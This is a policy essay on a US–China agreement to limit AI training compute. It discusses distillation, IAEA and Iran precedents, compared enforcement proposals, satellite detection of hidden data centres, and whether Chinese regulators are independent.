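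Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that September's results may be close to the most the relationship allows. IFP recommends that the two governments go further and use the talks to write joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare ways to verify each other's conduct.

China already requires developers to register and test models, though American officials sometimes talk as if only their own companies would face rules. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, says China has done this without dramatically slowing innovation. Chinese regulators therefore have some experience of supervising AI companies, but these requirements don't limit compute.

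### If the leader slows down

A limit on American companies might also slow Chinese ones. Lifland and colleagues point out that Chinese companies would have less capable American models to distil, and worse models and algorithms to steal. Distilling a model means training another model on its answers, which takes far fewer resources than developing the same abilities from scratch.

Suppose the American leader improves by 10 points a year and is 5 points ahead of a Chinese rival that is also improving by 10. A limit halves the leader's pace to 5. If the rival does all its own research, it catches up in a year. If 6 of its 10 points come from copying the leader, and copying slows in proportion to the leader's pace, the rival's pace falls to 7 and it takes two and a half years to catch up.

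Nobody knows how much of each foreign model's ability comes from public American models. Anthropic claims that Chinese laboratories have stayed close to American ones through large-scale distillation and loopholes in export controls, but Anthropic competes with the Chinese laboratories and has lobbied for tighter controls. *America First*, a blog post that argues for considering a slowdown by the United States alone, admits that its evidence is mostly "a few interesting tweets" and that Chinese researchers invented several techniques American laboratories now use. The post suggests measuring how much foreign models owe to public American ones, which seems a good idea.

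A rival can't take the lead by copying, because once it catches up it has nothing better to copy. This can make a modest American slowdown safer, but it isn't enough to make a long one safe. It also matters whether the slowdown affects only public releases or private development too. *America First* suggests that US companies could preserve their lead by delaying the release of new abilities while continuing to develop them privately. A compute limit that also restricted private research would reduce that lead.

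### Inspectors, a board and a council

If both states accepted limits, they might want an outside body to say who had broken them. The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons. Its inspectors visit sites and compare what they find with what the country has declared. A 35-country Board of Governors then judges whether the country has broken its agreement with the agency. The Board can withdraw technical help, but only the United Nations Security Council can impose sanctions that bind every country.

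The IAEA Board of Governors and the UN Security Council are made up of governments, which worry about a country's oil exports and allies in a way that inspectors measuring uranium don't have to. Iran's case shows how much these concerns can matter.

In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed two secret nuclear sites. By November 2003 the International Atomic Energy Agency had reported that Iran had hidden nuclear work for many years. The agency's Board criticised Iran but made no formal finding of non-compliance while Britain, France and Germany negotiated with Tehran to suspend its uranium enrichment. The Board made that finding on 24 September 2005, by 22 votes to 1 with 12 abstentions, after Iran had resumed some of the suspended work. It put off reporting Iran to the Security Council until 4 February 2006. The Council imposed its first sanctions that December, more than four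 years after the sites became public.

The delay may have been sensible, since Iran did suspend enrichment for a time, but a similar delay would be too long for a compute agreement. In the earlier example, a response that took longer than a year was too slow, even with an 80 per cent chance each quarter that the race stayed open.

The Council later found a way to make its penalties harder to block. Under the nuclear deal of 2015 it lifted its sanctions, but any of the main parties could start a process called *snapback*. The sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them off, so Iran's friends on the Council couldn't save it with a veto. (The EU's reversed vote on budget fines uses the same trick.)

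On 12 June 2025 the Board again found Iran in non-compliance, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions, because Iran had not cooperated fully since 2019 over undeclared nuclear material. Russia and China voted against. Israel attacked Iran the next day, the United States bombed nuclear sites later that month, and Iran suspended cooperation with the inspectors. Britain, France and Germany started snapback in August, and the sanctions returned in September.

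Snapback restored UN sanctions on Iran, although Russia or China would almost certainly have vetoed new ones in the Security Council. But both countries refuse to recognise the restored sanctions, which affect Iran only if other governments apply them. The IAEA also lost much of its access when it most needed to know where Iran's enriched uranium was. The bombing probably did more to cause this than the IAEA Board's finding, but any inspector whose access depends on the inspected country has reason to fear the consequences of a harsh report.

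The bigger difficulty with copying this model is that the United States and China, as permanent members of the Security Council, could each veto a penalty against itself. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also lets both keep nuclear weapons, and the IAEA inspects only the civilian sites they offer. A compute limit would have to restrain the leading countries first, but the nuclear system mainly restrains the others.

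### Who would judge and punish?

Belfield (2024) proposes leaving most of the work to national regulators in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. Companies would tell their government before a frontier training run, and the rules might later require its approval too. Regulators would halt runs that broke the rules and could punish the laboratories and data centres responsible. An international agency would check each country's system, and countries without its certificate couldn't import advanced chips.

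This penalty needs no vote at the Security Council, and very few companies make the chips. Belfield counts one to three companies at many steps of the supply chain, compared with 6 to 59 makers for each type of controlled nuclear equipment. But the threat is weak against the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. Taiwan relies on American support for its defence, so it seems very unlikely to refuse chips to American companies. China already can't buy the best chips, so it has less to lose. It would have even less to lose if it learned to make its own, though Bessent thinks it is probably many years behind.

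The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, has drafted a much stricter agreement, under which a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above a fixed size and outlaw research that brought superintelligence closer. According to Koopmanschap and Barten's *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), the ban would start at 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU's reporting threshold, and clusters as small as 16 H100s would be monitored. Two other plans they compare would set the ban at 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times higher. If either the United States or China cheated, only the other would be strong enough to make it stop, whatever the coalition's formal procedure.

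*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" with a ban at 10^25 FLOP. The paper compares it to income tax, which employers withhold before paying wages so that the state doesn't have to chase everyone afterwards. Similarly, hardware caps and chip licences would prevent most forbidden runs, and regulators would fine data centres or seize chips if some happened anyway. A panel of experts would revise the cap as algorithms improved, so a government that wanted leniency might try to influence the panel.

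The flexible hardware guarantees described earlier would do the most to remove the decision to punish, because a processor beside the chip would block forbidden work. If both states had to approve any change to the processor's rules, neither could loosen them alone. But the guarantees cover only chips that have the processor, and a state with its own factories could make chips without it.

| Proposal | Who judges a breach? | Who punishes it? | Where could leniency enter? |
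|---|---|---|---|
| Belfield | National regulators for companies, an international agency for countries | National regulators, and states that export chips | Exporters may not want to cut off a powerful ally |
| MIRI's draft | A coalition led by the US and China | Member governments | Each leader may excuse its own companies |
| Pause button | Regulators, using audits and chip records | Regulators, with fines and seizures | Experts could set the cap too high |
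| Flexible hardware guarantees | Nobody, once the rule is in the processor | Nobody, since the chip won't do the work | Whoever controls updates could loosen the rule |

### Seeing a rival's leniency

All these plans depend on each state learning quickly what the other is doing. This seems achievable at known sites. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors who could question staff and examine the hardware would make an unapproved run extremely hard to hide.

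Unknown sites are harder. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably spot a data centre with about 10,000 H100s, because it draws around 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment. A site with 1,000 chips could pass for a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 chips would fit in a shipping container. These estimates assume nobody is trying to hide the site. If a state is trying to, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips going undetected. At the speeds assumed earlier, a site at the top of that range could finish a 10^26 FLOP run in a month.

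They also report that researchers had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner. They expect much of the rest to be traceable too, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for.

Even if American inspectors learn that a Chinese company broke the limit, they still need to know whether Beijing punished it. The government could announce a fine and then return the money as a research grant. A shutdown is better evidence of punishment. Koopmanschap and Barten describe switching chips off and continuously checking that they stay off, which foreign inspectors could do without trusting the other country's accounts.

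### Regulators who answer to the Party

Several of these plans rely on national regulators, and some assume that those regulators are independent. *A Narrow Path*, another of the plans that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, would rely on regulators to revoke licences, shut down projects and even dissolve companies, and would protect them from political decisions. China's regulators lack that protection because they answer to the Communist Party, and they tend to enforce AI rules strictly when the Party's priorities demand it. A Chinese regulator told to overlook a national champion's training run would have nobody to appeal to.

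Local government leaders also benefit from growth and investment, so they have the same reason to protect a large AI company as Ohio's supervisors have to protect a bank in Cleveland. During China's clean-air campaign of 2013 to 2017, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported pollution and disabled monitors. This changed only when Beijing sent its own inspectors, who bypassed local officials.

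One suggested alternative is to rely on competence and verifiability instead of independence, as China's civil nuclear industry does. Chinese nuclear regulators sit inside Party-led ministries, but they work alongside IAEA inspectors who can check the results. For compute, foreign inspectors would similarly check chips, logs and power use, and wouldn't need to know whether officials enforced the limit out of principle or on the Party's orders.

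Verification would help with American enforcers too. The head of the US export-control bureau serves a president who bargains with Xi over chips, so Beijing has little reason to trust the bureau head's independence either. Verification would let each government see when the other had stopped punishing its own companies, though it wouldn't make either want to punish them. The agreement could survive only if each government saw this soon enough for its response to matter.
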